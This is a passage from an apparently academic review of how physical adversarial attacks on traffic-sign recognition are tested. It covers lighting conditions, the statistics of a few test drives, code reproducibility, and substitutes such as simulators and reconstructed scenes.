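In *SLAP*, the projector put about 800 lux on the sign. This multiplies the total light on the sign by 7.7 when the surrounding light is 120 lux, and by 2.3 when it is 600 lux. At 25,000 lux, the lower end of the range in the rooftop car tests, the projector would multiply the light by only 1.03, so the pattern would almost disappear.

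The researchers measured this decline indoors with a real stop sign and a phone camera, at distances from 1 to 12 m and angles up to 30° to either side. They made a separate projection for each network and light level. The classifiers in the table are the two that Eykholt and colleagues attacked in 2017. Mask R-CNN is a detector related to Faster R-CNN. Each figure is the share of frames in which the network did not report a stop sign.

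| Light on the sign | YOLO v3 | Mask R-CNN | German-sign classifier | American-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

All four networks recognized the unaltered sign well at 180 lux, apart from a few misses by the American-sign classifier, so dim light alone doesn't explain the high rates at the top of the table. The light level at which the attack stops working varies a lot between networks. Light also affects how well a projection made for one network works on another. A projection made for YOLO v3 hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 73.4% of frames at 120 lux but in only 3.6% at 300 lux.

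The researchers ran the road test shortly before sunset in early October, when they measured about 120 lux on the sign. A car approached the sign at 10 to 15 km/h, and they scored the frames taken between 18 m and about 7 m from it. The projection succeeded in every frame on both classifiers and in over 77% of frames on both detectors. The researchers say the attack needs less than about 400 lux, which by day means dark, overcast weather or the time around sunrise and sunset. It would probably have failed two hours earlier on a bright afternoon.

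The infrared lamp works in somewhat brighter surroundings. Zimmer and colleagues got visible patterns at up to 1,100 lux with a 12-watt lamp, but only up to 300 lux with a 5-watt one. At about 1,000 lux, they tried ten patterns for each of four kinds of misclassification. All succeeded indoors, and 80% to 100% succeeded in a parking lot. In simulated light, most targeted attacks on a German-sign classifier succeeded more than 90% of the time below 2,000 lux and less often in brighter light. The simulation went up to 5,000 lux, less than the 7,000 lux that Ma and colleagues measured under cloud.

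(Zimmer and colleagues presented the work at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.)

The spinning display in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* depends on the camera's exposure time. One bar of infrared lights draws the whole pattern as it turns, so the shutter has to stay open for at least one full turn:

exposure time ≥ 1 / turns per second

With the 0.3 milliseconds estimated above for a sunny day, the display would have to turn about 3,300 times a second. The researchers therefore ruled out tests in bright daylight and ran their daytime tests indoors. They then repeated the tests at night with two car headlamps, aligned as on a compact car and calibrated to the UN rules for headlamps.

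Some attacks worked better at night and others worse. With a full-circle pattern in front of a 30 km/h sign, one classifier misread 3.3% of frames at 5 m and 56.0% at 20 m by day, but all frames at all four distances at night. With a two-part pattern in front of a stop sign, another classifier misread 97.0% of frames at 15 m by day and 0.2% at night. The researchers attribute the failures at night to exposures too short to capture the pattern. Darkness usually lengthens exposures, but the headlamps' light on the reflective sign may have shortened them. The headlamps and the darkness changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

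*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes another attack of this type, which uses fluorescent ink that shows up only under an ultraviolet lamp. Testing these attacks at a favorable hour is fair because the attacker can choose the hour too. But the success rate then applies to that hour, and it can't be compared with the rate for a sticker that stays on the sign day and night unless the sticker was tested in the same light.

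### A narrow light window or a wide one

If testers compare six patches over a whole day, patches tried at noon and at 6 pm face different conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues avoided this by testing only in light that varied by a factor of 1.2, so a change in the light is unlikely to explain why two patches worked and the others failed. However, the result holds only for sunny afternoons.

Testing within a narrow time window also limits the number of runs. Three runs with each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car, and the researchers estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely. Zimmer and colleagues spread their drives over several hours and give this as one reason their results fluctuated.

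Ma and colleagues varied the light in their tests by a factor of 225, which is how they found that the stop-sign attack was weak at night. Testing a wide range of conditions is most useful when testers repeat the full set of runs in each one, including runs with the unaltered sign. If they film the unaltered sign only at noon, they can't tell whether a missed sign at dusk is due to the stickers or to the low light.

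Testers can also keep the light constant in a laboratory. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, from November 2025, describes such a protocol for person detection, not traffic signs. The researchers stand life-sized cardboard figures of six celebrities in a room with controlled light and show the patches on a screen in front of them. The pose, clothing, background and patch position stay the same from patch to patch. For each frame, the researchers take the detector's highest confidence that a person is present, then average this over the frames.

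Even there, the results jumped unexpectedly at some distances. The researchers suspect that losses in the camera's imaging and the surrounding light were the cause. In later trials with real people, all the patches that worked well were still sensitive to lighting.

Showing sign attacks on a screen could help rank them, since swapping an image is quicker and more exact than replacing a poster. But a screen produces its own light, so it doesn't darken with its surroundings as paper does, and it can't reproduce how reflective sheeting sends light back. To study the effect of lighting, testers would need to put real prints on real sign material and change the lamps.

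### Rain, fog and dirt

None of the studies in the table reports a physical test in rain or fog, although some simulators can render both. Fog is the easier one to reason about, because it reduces contrast with distance in a regular way. If visibility is V meters, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, the share that remains at distance D is

contrast left = e^(−3D / V)

In fog with a visibility of 100 m, a sign keeps 86% of its contrast at 5 m, 55% at 20 m and 30% at 40 m. The fog reduces the contrast of the stickers and the sign's own letters by the same factor.

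Rain leaves drops on the windshield and a film of water that makes the sign shine, and the wipers block some frames. Rain may also lift paper stickers or make the ink run. Dirt on the sign can cover the pattern, the letters or both. Dirt on the windshield blocks a fixed part of the image, so it may hide a sign for part of the approach. It also scatters light from the low sun and oncoming headlamps across the image.

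Bad weather would probably raise the plain success rate of a hiding attack, because the detector would also miss more unaltered signs. The attack gain would probably fall, because the stickers would have fewer correct detections to remove. Appearing attacks and targeted misclassifications would probably succeed less often, because the camera has to capture the pattern clearly enough for the detector to output a particular label. For these attacks, rates measured in dry daylight probably overestimate the year-round rate. A particular pattern can still do better in poor light, as in the night results of Jia and colleagues.

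## How many runs does a reliable result need?

The light changes over an afternoon, so a team can fit only a few drives into one test, though each drive gives hundreds of frames. Frames from one drive share the same print, light, camera and background, so the attack tends to succeed or fail on them together. A success rate out of 400 such frames is therefore less precise than one out of 400 independent frames, where the result in one frame wouldn't help to predict the result in another.

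### What 400 frames are worth

Suppose a drive yields n frames, and the results in any two of them have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same. If σ² is the variance of a single frame's result, the sum of all the results contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². The variance of their average is therefore

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent frames it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would leave the same uncertainty:

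effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 400 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 400 / 200.5, or about two. It is about 10 with ρ = 0.1 and about 80 with ρ = 0.01. At a measured success rate of 70%, the margin of error is about ±4.5 percentage points for 400 independent frames and about ±28 points for ten.

More frames from the same drive hardly help, because a drive's effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between its frames. At ρ = 0.5, 4,000 frames from one drive are equivalent to about two independent frames, while 400 frames from each of ten drives are equivalent to about 20.

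The formula assumes the same correlation between every pair of frames, but in a real drive neighboring frames are more alike than frames 30 m apart. If the correlation is 0.95 between neighbors and falls by the same factor with each further frame, 400 frames carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and a longer recording adds more. Conditions that last the whole drive, such as a poor print or an overcast sky, cause the correlation that doesn't fade.

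Estimating the strength of that lasting correlation requires at least two drives to compare. Suppose three drives have per-frame success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%. The variance of those rates is 0.04, and the variance of a single frame at the average rate is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Their ratio, 0.19, is a rough estimate of ρ, so each drive gives about as much information as five independent frames, however many frames the camera took.

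Wang, Luo and colleagues based each stop-sign detection rate on at least 400 video frames. A car at 25 mph (40 km/h) crosses a 5 m distance bin in less than half a second, so a phone recording 30 frames a second would capture about 13 frames. Collecting 400 would take about 30 passes at that speed or one pass slower than walking pace. The researchers describe recording a video in each bin, which suggests the slow pass. Its frames would be little more than a centimeter apart, so they would provide much less evidence than 400 independent frames.

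Researchers who evaluate driving software often handle this by resampling whole stretches of driving. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 6,019 frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. It draws 150 scenes at random with repeats, keeps every frame in each one, and recalculates the result. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) also resamples whole driving logs, which contain several scenes, and flags a change as unsupported if either interval includes zero.

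In a sign test, the natural unit to resample is the drive, or the day if drives on the same afternoon share the same light. But three drives allow only ten different resamples. If all three drives had the same outcome, every resample gives the same result and the interval shrinks to a single point. Tests with so few drives need another method to calculate the interval.

### Intervals for a handful of drives

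If each drive counts as one success or failure, an exact binomial interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result. After n successes in n drives, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate p at which such a perfect record would occur only 2.5% of the time:

pⁿ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

Three successes in three drives are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and three failures with a rate as high as 71%.

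| Successful drives | 95% interval for the true rate | A test with this result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% | Each of the two signs that Jia and colleagues drove past in a production car |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% | 28 of the 30 combinations tested by Wang, Xie and colleagues |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | The other two combinations |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | The older hiding attacks at each speed in the simulated car of Wang, Luo and colleagues |
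| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | One scenario of Ma and colleagues, if every pass succeeded |
| 29 of 30 | 83% to 99.9% | All scenarios of Ma and colleagues, if 97% stands for 29 of 30 |
| 30 of 30 | 88% to 100% | – |

The number of drives needed depends on the claim. Six successes in six drives are enough to show that an attack works more than half the time. Showing that it works at least 90% of the time takes 36 successes in a row, and showing at least 95% takes 72. Attacks that work only sometimes are the hardest to measure, since 15 successes in 30 drives are consistent with any true rate from 31% to 69%.

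Testers also have to show that the car wouldn't have missed the sign anyway. Suppose a car misses the altered sign in all three drives and the clean sign in none of three. If the alteration made no difference, the three misses could fall among the six drives in 20 equally likely ways. Only one of those puts all three on the altered sign, so the probability of this result is 5%, or 10% if the opposite result would also have counted as a finding. Three drives per sign therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test, however clear the outcome. With four drives per sign, the same pattern has a two-sided probability of about 3%.

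### Do three identical runs settle the matter?

In the rooftop car tests, all three drives with each combination of car, sign and patch had the same outcome. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that this makes further testing of a single combination unnecessary. They say that standard statistical tests divide by the standard deviation, which is zero here, and that data matching a hypothesis exactly need no test to confirm it. They add that each approach gave the car many chances to detect the sign, and they still saw no variation.

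Three identical results don't show that the underlying rate is 0% or 100%, even though the sample variance is zero. A patch with a true success rate of 20% fails three times in a row about half the time. Three failures are consistent with true rates of 0%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The exact interval doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so it works for these data and gives the 71% and 29% limits above.

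The many moments within an approach add little evidence either, because the display shows only the end result. On a car that remembers signs, a single detection makes a hiding attack fail, so a drive can fail whether the patch never hides the sign or hides it nine times out of ten. The successful drives are stronger evidence, since the two patches that worked had to hide the sign throughout an approach of more than 20 seconds, but the light and the print were the same the whole time.

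The evidence on those two patches is better. Both hid the stop sign from car C2, which displayed the sign in all 15 of its other stop-sign drives, three with a clean sign and 12 with patches that failed. If those 15 drives are typical, C2 misses a stop sign without being fooled by a patch at most 22% of the time, and the chance of three such misses in a row is at most about 1%. The two patches almost certainly had an effect, but how often they would work is much less certain.

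The overall result is stronger, because two successes in 30 combinations give an interval of 1% to 22%, far below the 51.6% average of the published transfer rates. If the true rate were 51.6%, two or fewer successes in 30 would happen about twice in ten million tests. The combinations share cars and patches, so they aren't fully independent. But even if they counted as only ten independent trials, one success or none would occur less than 1% of the time at that rate.

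Wang, Xie and colleagues report p < 0.02 for the overall rate on four standard tests but don't state which rate they tested it against. The figure would fit a comparison of all 90 drives with a rate of zero, where a t-test gives p ≈ 0.01. That test treats three drives with the same combination as three separate pieces of evidence. Counting each combination once raises p to about 0.16. The comparison with the published rates doesn't depend on how the drives are counted.

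Doing 30 drives per sign is hard in practice because it would take ten hours or more, and the light would change during that time. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest an indoor test facility with controlled light, but they know of no earlier study that had one and doubt that it would reproduce outdoor conditions.

More drives may have been feasible, though, judging by the team's own figures. Three drives past each of 14 signs took a little over two hours, and ten times as many would take only about five times as long, because part of the time goes into changing signs. If these figures are accurate, each drive takes about 1.3 minutes and each sign change about 5 minutes. Thirty drives each past the two successful patches and a clean stop sign would then take just over two hours. That would raise the lower limit on the success rate for a patch with a perfect record from 29% to 88%, and the new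 drives would avoid the bias from selecting those two patches for their earlier results. Even ten times as many drives past all 14 signs would take only about ten hours, which would fit into four sunny afternoons if the team could keep the car that long.

### Which signs reach the road

Driving past one printed sign more times gives a more reliable result for that print, but little evidence of how another print would do. The signs that researchers print are also rarely typical of the ones they design. The road test by Sitawarin and colleagues covers only two examples of each kind, regardless of the number of frames, and all of them had done well in simulated views with random changes of brightness, perspective and size.

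The table compares all the candidates with the printed signs on the second classifier, which the researchers had not used to design them.

| Kind of sign | Candidates | Success rate of all candidates in simulated views | Success rate on the road, better of two printed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered traffic signs | 440 | 6.1% | 96.7% |
| Altered logos | 140 | 12.6% | 32.7% |
| Altered blank discs | 180 | 6.0% | 97.7% |

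Selection probably explains much of the gap, but simulated views also differ from a real approach, and the road rate leaves out frames in which the software detected no sign. Selection doesn't guarantee a good result. On the classifier that the researchers did use for the design, the full set of logos succeeded in 65.1% of simulated views, but the two chosen logos succeeded in only 52.5% of frames on the road. The researchers suspect that one of the two had a harder target label.

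Choosing signs by their test scores also inflates those scores. If 100 patches each work in half of drives, about 12 will succeed in three drives out of three by luck. A team that reported only those 12 would publish a success rate of 100%, but a second round of drives would give about 50%. Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this for the first classifier by choosing signs in simulation and scoring them on the road. Their road scores for the second classifier are more prone to this inflation, because they chose the better sign of each pair using the same videos they scored.

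Morgulis and colleagues chose by hand which signs to print, looking for high scores but also a range of visibility, from faint alterations to obvious ones, so they didn't simply print the strongest. They don't state how many signs they printed, and the uncertainty of their 40% success rate depends on that number. If 4 of 10 signs worked, the 95% interval is 12% to 74%, and if 8 of 20 did, it is 19% to 64%. Extra laps would hardly narrow the interval, because the signs that worked did so in almost every lap.

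### Rebuilding a published attack

Repeating a test with the same print shows whether a result is stable. Rebuilding the attack from its description is a harder check, because the new team has to make its own pattern, print and recording. Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt three hiding attacks before their car tests. On the original detectors, two came within 3 percentage points of their published success rates, while the third, from *Seeing isn't Believing*, was 24 points higher. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to the settings they used to generate the patterns and the real-world images they collected. Chance could also explain part of the 24-point difference, since nobody has published how much these per-frame rates vary from day to day.

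The same research group had already tested *Seeing isn't Believing* in a 2023 study, in which Wang, Luo and colleagues printed stop-sign images from the attack's inventors. YOLO v3 missed those signs in about 30% of frames, averaged over the distance bins out to 30 m. It missed the version that the group later rebuilt in 87.1% of frames over nearly the same bins. Between 10 and 15 m, the rates were 0% for the inventors' signs and 82% for the rebuilt version. The inventors' pattern may have suited their own trained copy of YOLO v3 but not the copy used in the 2023 study. In the 2023 paper, the group gives that explanation for the same attack's poor result on Faster R-CNN.

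Wang, Luo and colleagues could have checked this directly with the original code, but the inventors of the attacks couldn't provide it when asked.

### How often researchers release code

Shen and colleagues searched for the code behind the 53 papers in their 2022 survey of attacks and defenses for self-driving software. They found released code for seven of the 34 papers from security conferences (20.6%) and for only one of 12 papers on attacks against sensors. The share was over 50% for papers from computer vision and machine learning conferences, and 50% for security papers on speech recognition. They therefore doubt that security researchers are unwilling to share, and point to the hardware in many driving attacks, which is harder to publish than a program.

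More recent figures cover security research in general, not just driving. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani and Rossow, 2026) found released code for 1,388 of 2,268 recorded papers, or 61%, from the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. The records may not include every accepted paper, so the true rate may differ, but the figure suggests that sharing code has become much more common in security research. One of the four conferences, USENIX Security, now requires authors to release their materials.

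In computer vision, the share of papers with code has started to fall. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found code for 1,267 of the 2,872 papers (44%) at CVPR 2025, the field's largest conference, compared with about 48% in 2022.

Released code often doesn't run. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking nearly 750 papers on AI in security from 2013 to 2022. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), they could run 46% of the code packages, and only 20% of the repositories they tested produced the published results. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) puts the share that ran at 44% and reports no statistically significant improvement from conference committees set up to check code.

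Help from the original researchers can matter as much as code. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without looking at their code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, and with 85% when the papers' authors helped. Wang, Xie and colleagues consulted the inventors of all three sign attacks, but one of their rebuilt versions still differed from the published rate by 24 percentage points.

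## Can miniature signs, simulators or reconstructed scenes replace road tests?

Road tests are slow, and most teams manage only a few drives per sign. Many researchers therefore use a faster substitute, such as a small print, a television, an edited photograph, a driving simulator or a 3D model of a real place. A substitute can supply thousands of pictures in a day. How far those pictures can be trusted to predict road results depends on how closely researchers have compared them with photographs of a real sign, and from what distance.

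### Small prints at arm's length

The phone photographs of A4 prints in *The Outline of Deception* came from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m. By the pinhole relation, two signs look equally wide to the same camera if their width divided by their distance is the same, so

equivalent distance = test distance × 75 cm / width of the print

A sign printed on A4 paper with narrow margins is about 19 cm wide, so the three test distances correspond to 2.0, 3.9 and 5.9 m from a 75 cm sign. A car at 25 mph (40 km/h) travels from the farthest of these points to the nearest in about a third of a second, and it should have started braking 12 m earlier. The viewing angles of 0° and 15° don't match a road either. From a car 5.9 m away in a lane 3 m to the side, the angle is about 30°.

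The test also leaves out the low-resolution images that make up most of an approach. The classifiers took 128 by 128 pixel images, and the phone's photographs were 3,072 pixels wide. At 1.5 m, a 19 cm print spans more than 128 of those pixels with any lens narrower than 113°, which includes ordinary phone lenses, so the software always had to shrink the sign. With the Waymo camera used in earlier examples, a 75 cm sign is 128 pixels wide at about 12 m, and software has to enlarge every crop taken from farther away.

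The 78.3% success rate mentioned earlier came from these easy views, tested on the classifier used to design the signs. On three other classifiers, the same prints succeeded in 43.3% to 51.7% of photographs.

Testers could fix the distance problem by stepping back. A 19 cm print seen from 11.4 m looks the same size as a 75 cm sign at 45 m, so a long corridor is enough to simulate the whole approach. They would also have to scale the photographs down until the sign has as many pixels as it would in the car's camera. Even then, the printer's dots and the paper's grain wouldn't shrink with the sign, and A4 paper doesn't reflect headlamps as road signs do.

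### A wall and a model car

Another simple test imitates a car approaching a sign. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera straight toward them. They tested three network designs, each trained once on American and once on German signs, against an inconspicuous alteration that resembles dirt or graffiti and a more visible one. As a baseline, they used a video of a drive past an ordinary stop sign, and no network gave that sign the attacker's label.

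The success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The smallest network trained on American signs, the design Eykholt and colleagues attacked in 2017, gave the attacker's label in every frame for both alterations. A larger one did so in 52% and 61% of frames. The third network never did, although it had labeled the same two images "Speed Limit 45" with 89% and almost 100% confidence before they were printed. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that the almost invisible changes were too faint.

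This test gives a useful result with only a printer and a wall. If an attack fails on the wall, there is little reason to test it on a road. Success on the wall is weaker evidence, because the camera always faces the sign head-on, against a plain background and without vibration from a vehicle. The 0% baseline shows only that no network read the ordinary sign as the attacker's label. A network could have misread it as some other sign and still scored 0%.

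D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, used the QCar, a small research vehicle with a front camera and computer. They trained the detector on pictures that imitate the camera's view, including its lens distortion, and ran it on the vehicle in real time. The vehicle and the sign stood still, 0.30 to 0.90 m apart, while the detector ran for 15 seconds. Five kinds of patch, three sizes, three places on the sign and five distances gave 225 combinations, which take less than an hour to record.

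Two of the five patches were plain white and black squares. The other three carried patterns designed to lower the detector's confidence in the stop sign. The table gives the results for the largest size. The last three columns show how much each patch changed the average confidence, which can range from 0 to 1.

| Distance | Confidence, clean sign | White square | Black square | Average of three patterns |
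|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

At 0.30 m, the white square alone caused about three-quarters of the drop that the patterns did, so most of the effect there comes from covering part of the sign. From 0.45 m on, at least one plain square caused a larger drop than the patterns. The plain-square control changes the conclusion here, and few of the road tests described earlier included one.

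The table shows changes in confidence, not success rates. The lowest average confidence for any combination of patch, size and distance was about 0.40, and the tests described earlier used detection cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.4. A frame with average confidence would therefore still have counted as a detection, although single frames or placements may have fallen below the cut-off. Nothing moved during the 15 seconds, so each recording is close to a single observation, however many frames it contains.

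### Television before the road

Morgulis and colleagues used their television test to choose signs for a road test. They needed many candidates because the best design settings varied from sign to sign. Computing each one took one to four minutes, or 25 to 100 hours for 1,500 candidates. Printing them all and driving past them would have taken far longer.

A television can show a much larger sign than fits on an A4 sheet. If the sign on the screen was 60 cm wide, the camera positions 7 to 15 m away are equivalent to 9 to 19 m from a 75 cm sign, a range that reaches the braking point for 25 mph. The camera, distance and viewing angle are real, but the colors differ from those of a print, and a screen has the lighting problems described earlier.

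Morgulis and colleagues are among the few who followed a substitute test with a road test on a real car. Far more of the printed signs fooled the car than they had expected, which suggests that screening candidates with the substitute helped. But their expectation was only a guess. To measure the benefit, they would have had to print some of the rejected candidates and drive past those too.

### Patches rendered into real photographs

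Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP* (2023), kept real streets and made only the patch artificial. They started from a public collection of street photographs from around the world and prepared 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 pictures. For each sign, they worked out how a flat patch on its face would appear from the camera's position. They also estimated the light on the sign and adjusted the patch to match:

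displayed brightness = α × patch brightness + β

β is the brightness that 20% of the sign's pixels fall below, and α is the difference between that value and the one that 80% fall below. Suppose the two values are 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). The white parts of the patch then appear at 0.6 and the black parts at 0.2, so the patch looks as dull as the sign around it.

To check realism, the team photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a real patch, and compared the 44 pairs with their renderings. Adjusting for perspective placed the corners of the patch about a third more accurately than moving and resizing it did. This check covers the patch's appearance, but not whether a detector reacts to the rendered patch as it does to the real one.

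Hingun and colleagues then compared their method with the simpler method common in earlier work, which pastes a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. The table gives success rates on three detectors whose internals the attacker knew, with signs grouped by shape and size. An attack succeeded if the detector found the clean sign but missed or misread the patched one.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN: drawn signs | Real photos | YOLOF: drawn signs | Real photos | DINO: drawn signs | Real photos |
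|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 in | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 in | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 in | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The attack's success rate was higher on drawn signs than on real photographs in every case. With the smallest patch, the drawn signs also made YOLOF look much easier to fool than Faster R-CNN, but the two were equal on real photographs. Lighting explains part of the gap between drawn signs and photographs, since leaving out the light adjustment raised the success rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 points on Faster R-CNN.

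Hingun and colleagues conclude that existing attacks fail on most images and that patch attacks may be a smaller threat than researchers thought. The table supports this only for small patches. The largest patches, which they describe as close in size to those Eykholt and colleagues used in 2018, succeed on more than 80% of signs. In a harder version of the benchmark with 100 types of sign, the largest patches raised the share of missed or misread signs by 46 to 54 percentage points, and the smallest by 11 to 18.

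Unlike a road test, the rendered photographs give an exact clean-sign baseline, because the same picture exists with and without the patch. However, they show each sign from only one position, so there is no approach over which to calculate a per-track rate. The method adjusts the patch's shape and brightness but adds no blur or camera noise, so the patch is cleaner than a photographed one, which probably favors the attacker.

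Sign size causes an error in the other direction, because the photographs don't show how large a sign is and the team assigned each type one standard size. If they treated a 24-inch sign as 36 inches wide, a 10-inch patch would look like a 6.7-inch one.

### Twenty real approaches and one simulated one

A simulator can reproduce a car's whole approach to a sign, including how the car reacts to detections. Shen and colleagues put the price of a self-driving test vehicle at about $250,000, which is one reason they ran their stop-sign tests in a simulator. They also compared the simulator with a real road, which few teams do.

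They reserved a dead-end road, fixed a printed *ShapeShifter* sign over a portable stop sign, and drove toward it at 10 mph (16 km/h) from 300 ft (91 m) with a phone on the windshield. They recorded 20 drives, moving the sign between drives, and one approach on a similar road in the simulator. Faster R-CNN then gave a confidence for the stop sign in each frame. They aligned the recordings at 20 frames a second and calculated the correlation between the simulated approach and each real one. A correlation of 1 means two curves rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80.

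Shen and colleagues call this sufficient fidelity for testing such attacks. The simulated curve clearly resembles the real ones, but several things limit what the correlation can prove:

- It ignores the level of the curves. Suppose the simulated confidences in four frames are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, and the real ones are half as high. The correlation is a perfect 1, but with a cut-off of 0.3 the detector reports the sign in three simulated frames and only one real frame.
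- A correlation of 0.75 means that the simulated curve accounts for 56% of the variation in the real one (0.75²). At 0.62, it accounts for 38%.
- Distance alone may produce much of the correlation. Every approach includes a stretch in which the sign is too small to detect, so even the curve of a clean sign might correlate with that of an altered one. Shen and colleagues give no such comparison.
- All 20 correlations were statistically significant, but a drive of 300 ft at 10 mph gives about 400 frames. A test that treats that many frames as independent would call even a correlation of 0.1 significant.

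The 0.75 correlation may also understate how well the simulator matches real drives. Small differences in speed shift a real curve against the simulated one, which lowers the correlation even if the simulator renders the sign perfectly. Correlating the 20 real drives with each other would have shown how closely real approaches match. If their average correlation were also 0.75, the simulator would match a real drive about as well as another real drive does.

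The same paper also compares attack outcomes in simulation with those in the original physical tests, which is easier to interpret. Shen and colleagues placed the simulated camera at the 15 combinations of distance and angle from the original *ShapeShifter* tests. The attack succeeded at 12 of them, compared with 11 in the original, and the only disagreement was the head-on position at 25 ft (7.6 m). The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues hid the simulated sign from YOLO v2 in 66.4% of frames, compared with 63.5% in the original outdoor test. Both comparisons used distances much shorter than those at which a car at normal speed would start to brake.

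The team couldn't reproduce the published results for the third attack, from *Seeing isn't Believing*. They made the detector miss the sign at random, at the rates the original paper gives for each distance and angle, instead of showing a sign to the simulated camera. This part of the test simulates the car's behavior but provides no new evidence about the attack.

The simulated weather had very little effect. At 25 mph, *ShapeShifter* hid the sign in 88.0% of frames within 20 m at sunny noon, 88.8% under cloud and 86.7% in rain. The results for noon and sunset were identical to a tenth of a percentage point at all three distance ranges. The attack may be that insensitive to light, or the simulator's sunset may barely change the sign. When Ma and colleagues filmed a printed false stop sign, its success rate fell by almost 11 percentage points from sun to cloud. Their attack makes a sign appear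 instead of hiding one, so the results don't conflict directly. Shen and colleagues' comparison with real drives didn't vary the weather, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Rebuilding a real place

A simulator shows an invented road, while the method in *AdvScene* starts from photographs of a real place, taken from many sides. Software represents the place as many small, semi-transparent colored blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the photographs. It can then draw the place from positions where nobody took a picture.

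The next step adds the patch. Only one picture shows it, taken from the "anchor view", and many 3D arrangements would look right from there. For instance, the patch could float in front of the sign and appear to separate from it when the camera moved. The software therefore fits a flat surface to the front of the sign, keeps the patch close to that surface, and penalizes changes elsewhere in the scene.

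The patch then stays fixed while the researchers vary the viewing conditions. They call the set of conditions in which the attack works its operational envelope:

E = {θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1}

θ is one viewing condition, made up of the camera's position, direction and lens settings. Θ is the set of all the conditions under test, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. An ordinary success rate is the share of the tested conditions that fall inside the envelope, so it changes with the choice of Θ. The envelope shows where the attack works, for example up to 3 m away and 45° to the side.

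### An overall match of 99.3%

To check the reconstructions, the researchers used seven scenes, averaging about 305 pictures each. Three contained road signs (a stop sign, a slow sign and a speed limit sign), and the others contained a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. The researchers attached a printed patch to each object, photographed it from many positions, estimated the camera positions, and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same positions. They then ran a classifier on both the photographs and the renderings.

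They did the same with a simpler method that bends the flat patch to fit the view and pastes it onto the rendered picture. The table gives the success rate in each group of distances and angles. The error is the difference in percentage points from the success rate on the real photographs.

| Distance and angle | Real photos | Reconstruction | Error | Pasted patch | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
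| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | −4.0 | 50.0% | −12.6 |
| Under 1 m, 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | +1.5 | 57.7% | +27.4 |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | −0.2 | 59.9% | +59.7 |
| 1–3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | +3.0 | 44.5% | −16.2 |
| 1–3 m, 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | +4.4 | 47.2% | −1.8 |
| 1–3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | −5.3 | 55.6% | −11.3 |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | +17.5 | 13.9% | −10.8 |
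| Over 3 m, 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | +14.6 | 8.3% | −11.9 |
| All pictures | 45.3% | 46.0% | +0.7 | 51.7% | +6.5 |

*AdvScene* measures agreement as 100% minus the size of the error. Over all pictures, the reconstruction scores 99.3% and the pasted patch scores 93.5%. In the close, oblique group, the pasted patch scores only 40.3%, because the pasted attack works more than half the time while the real one almost never does. The pasted patch's overall score is high because it overestimates the attack's success in two groups and underestimates it in the other six, so the errors largely cancel.

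The reconstruction benefits from the same effect, though less. Its average absolute error over the eight groups is 6.3 points, nine times the overall error of 0.7. Beyond 3 m, it overstates the attack by about 70% (relative), and agreement drops to 82.5% in the head-on group. This barely affects the overall figure because, judging from the errors, at most about 30% of the pictures came from beyond 3 m. In the two groups beyond 3 m, the pasted patch is closer to the real photographs, though it understates the attack.

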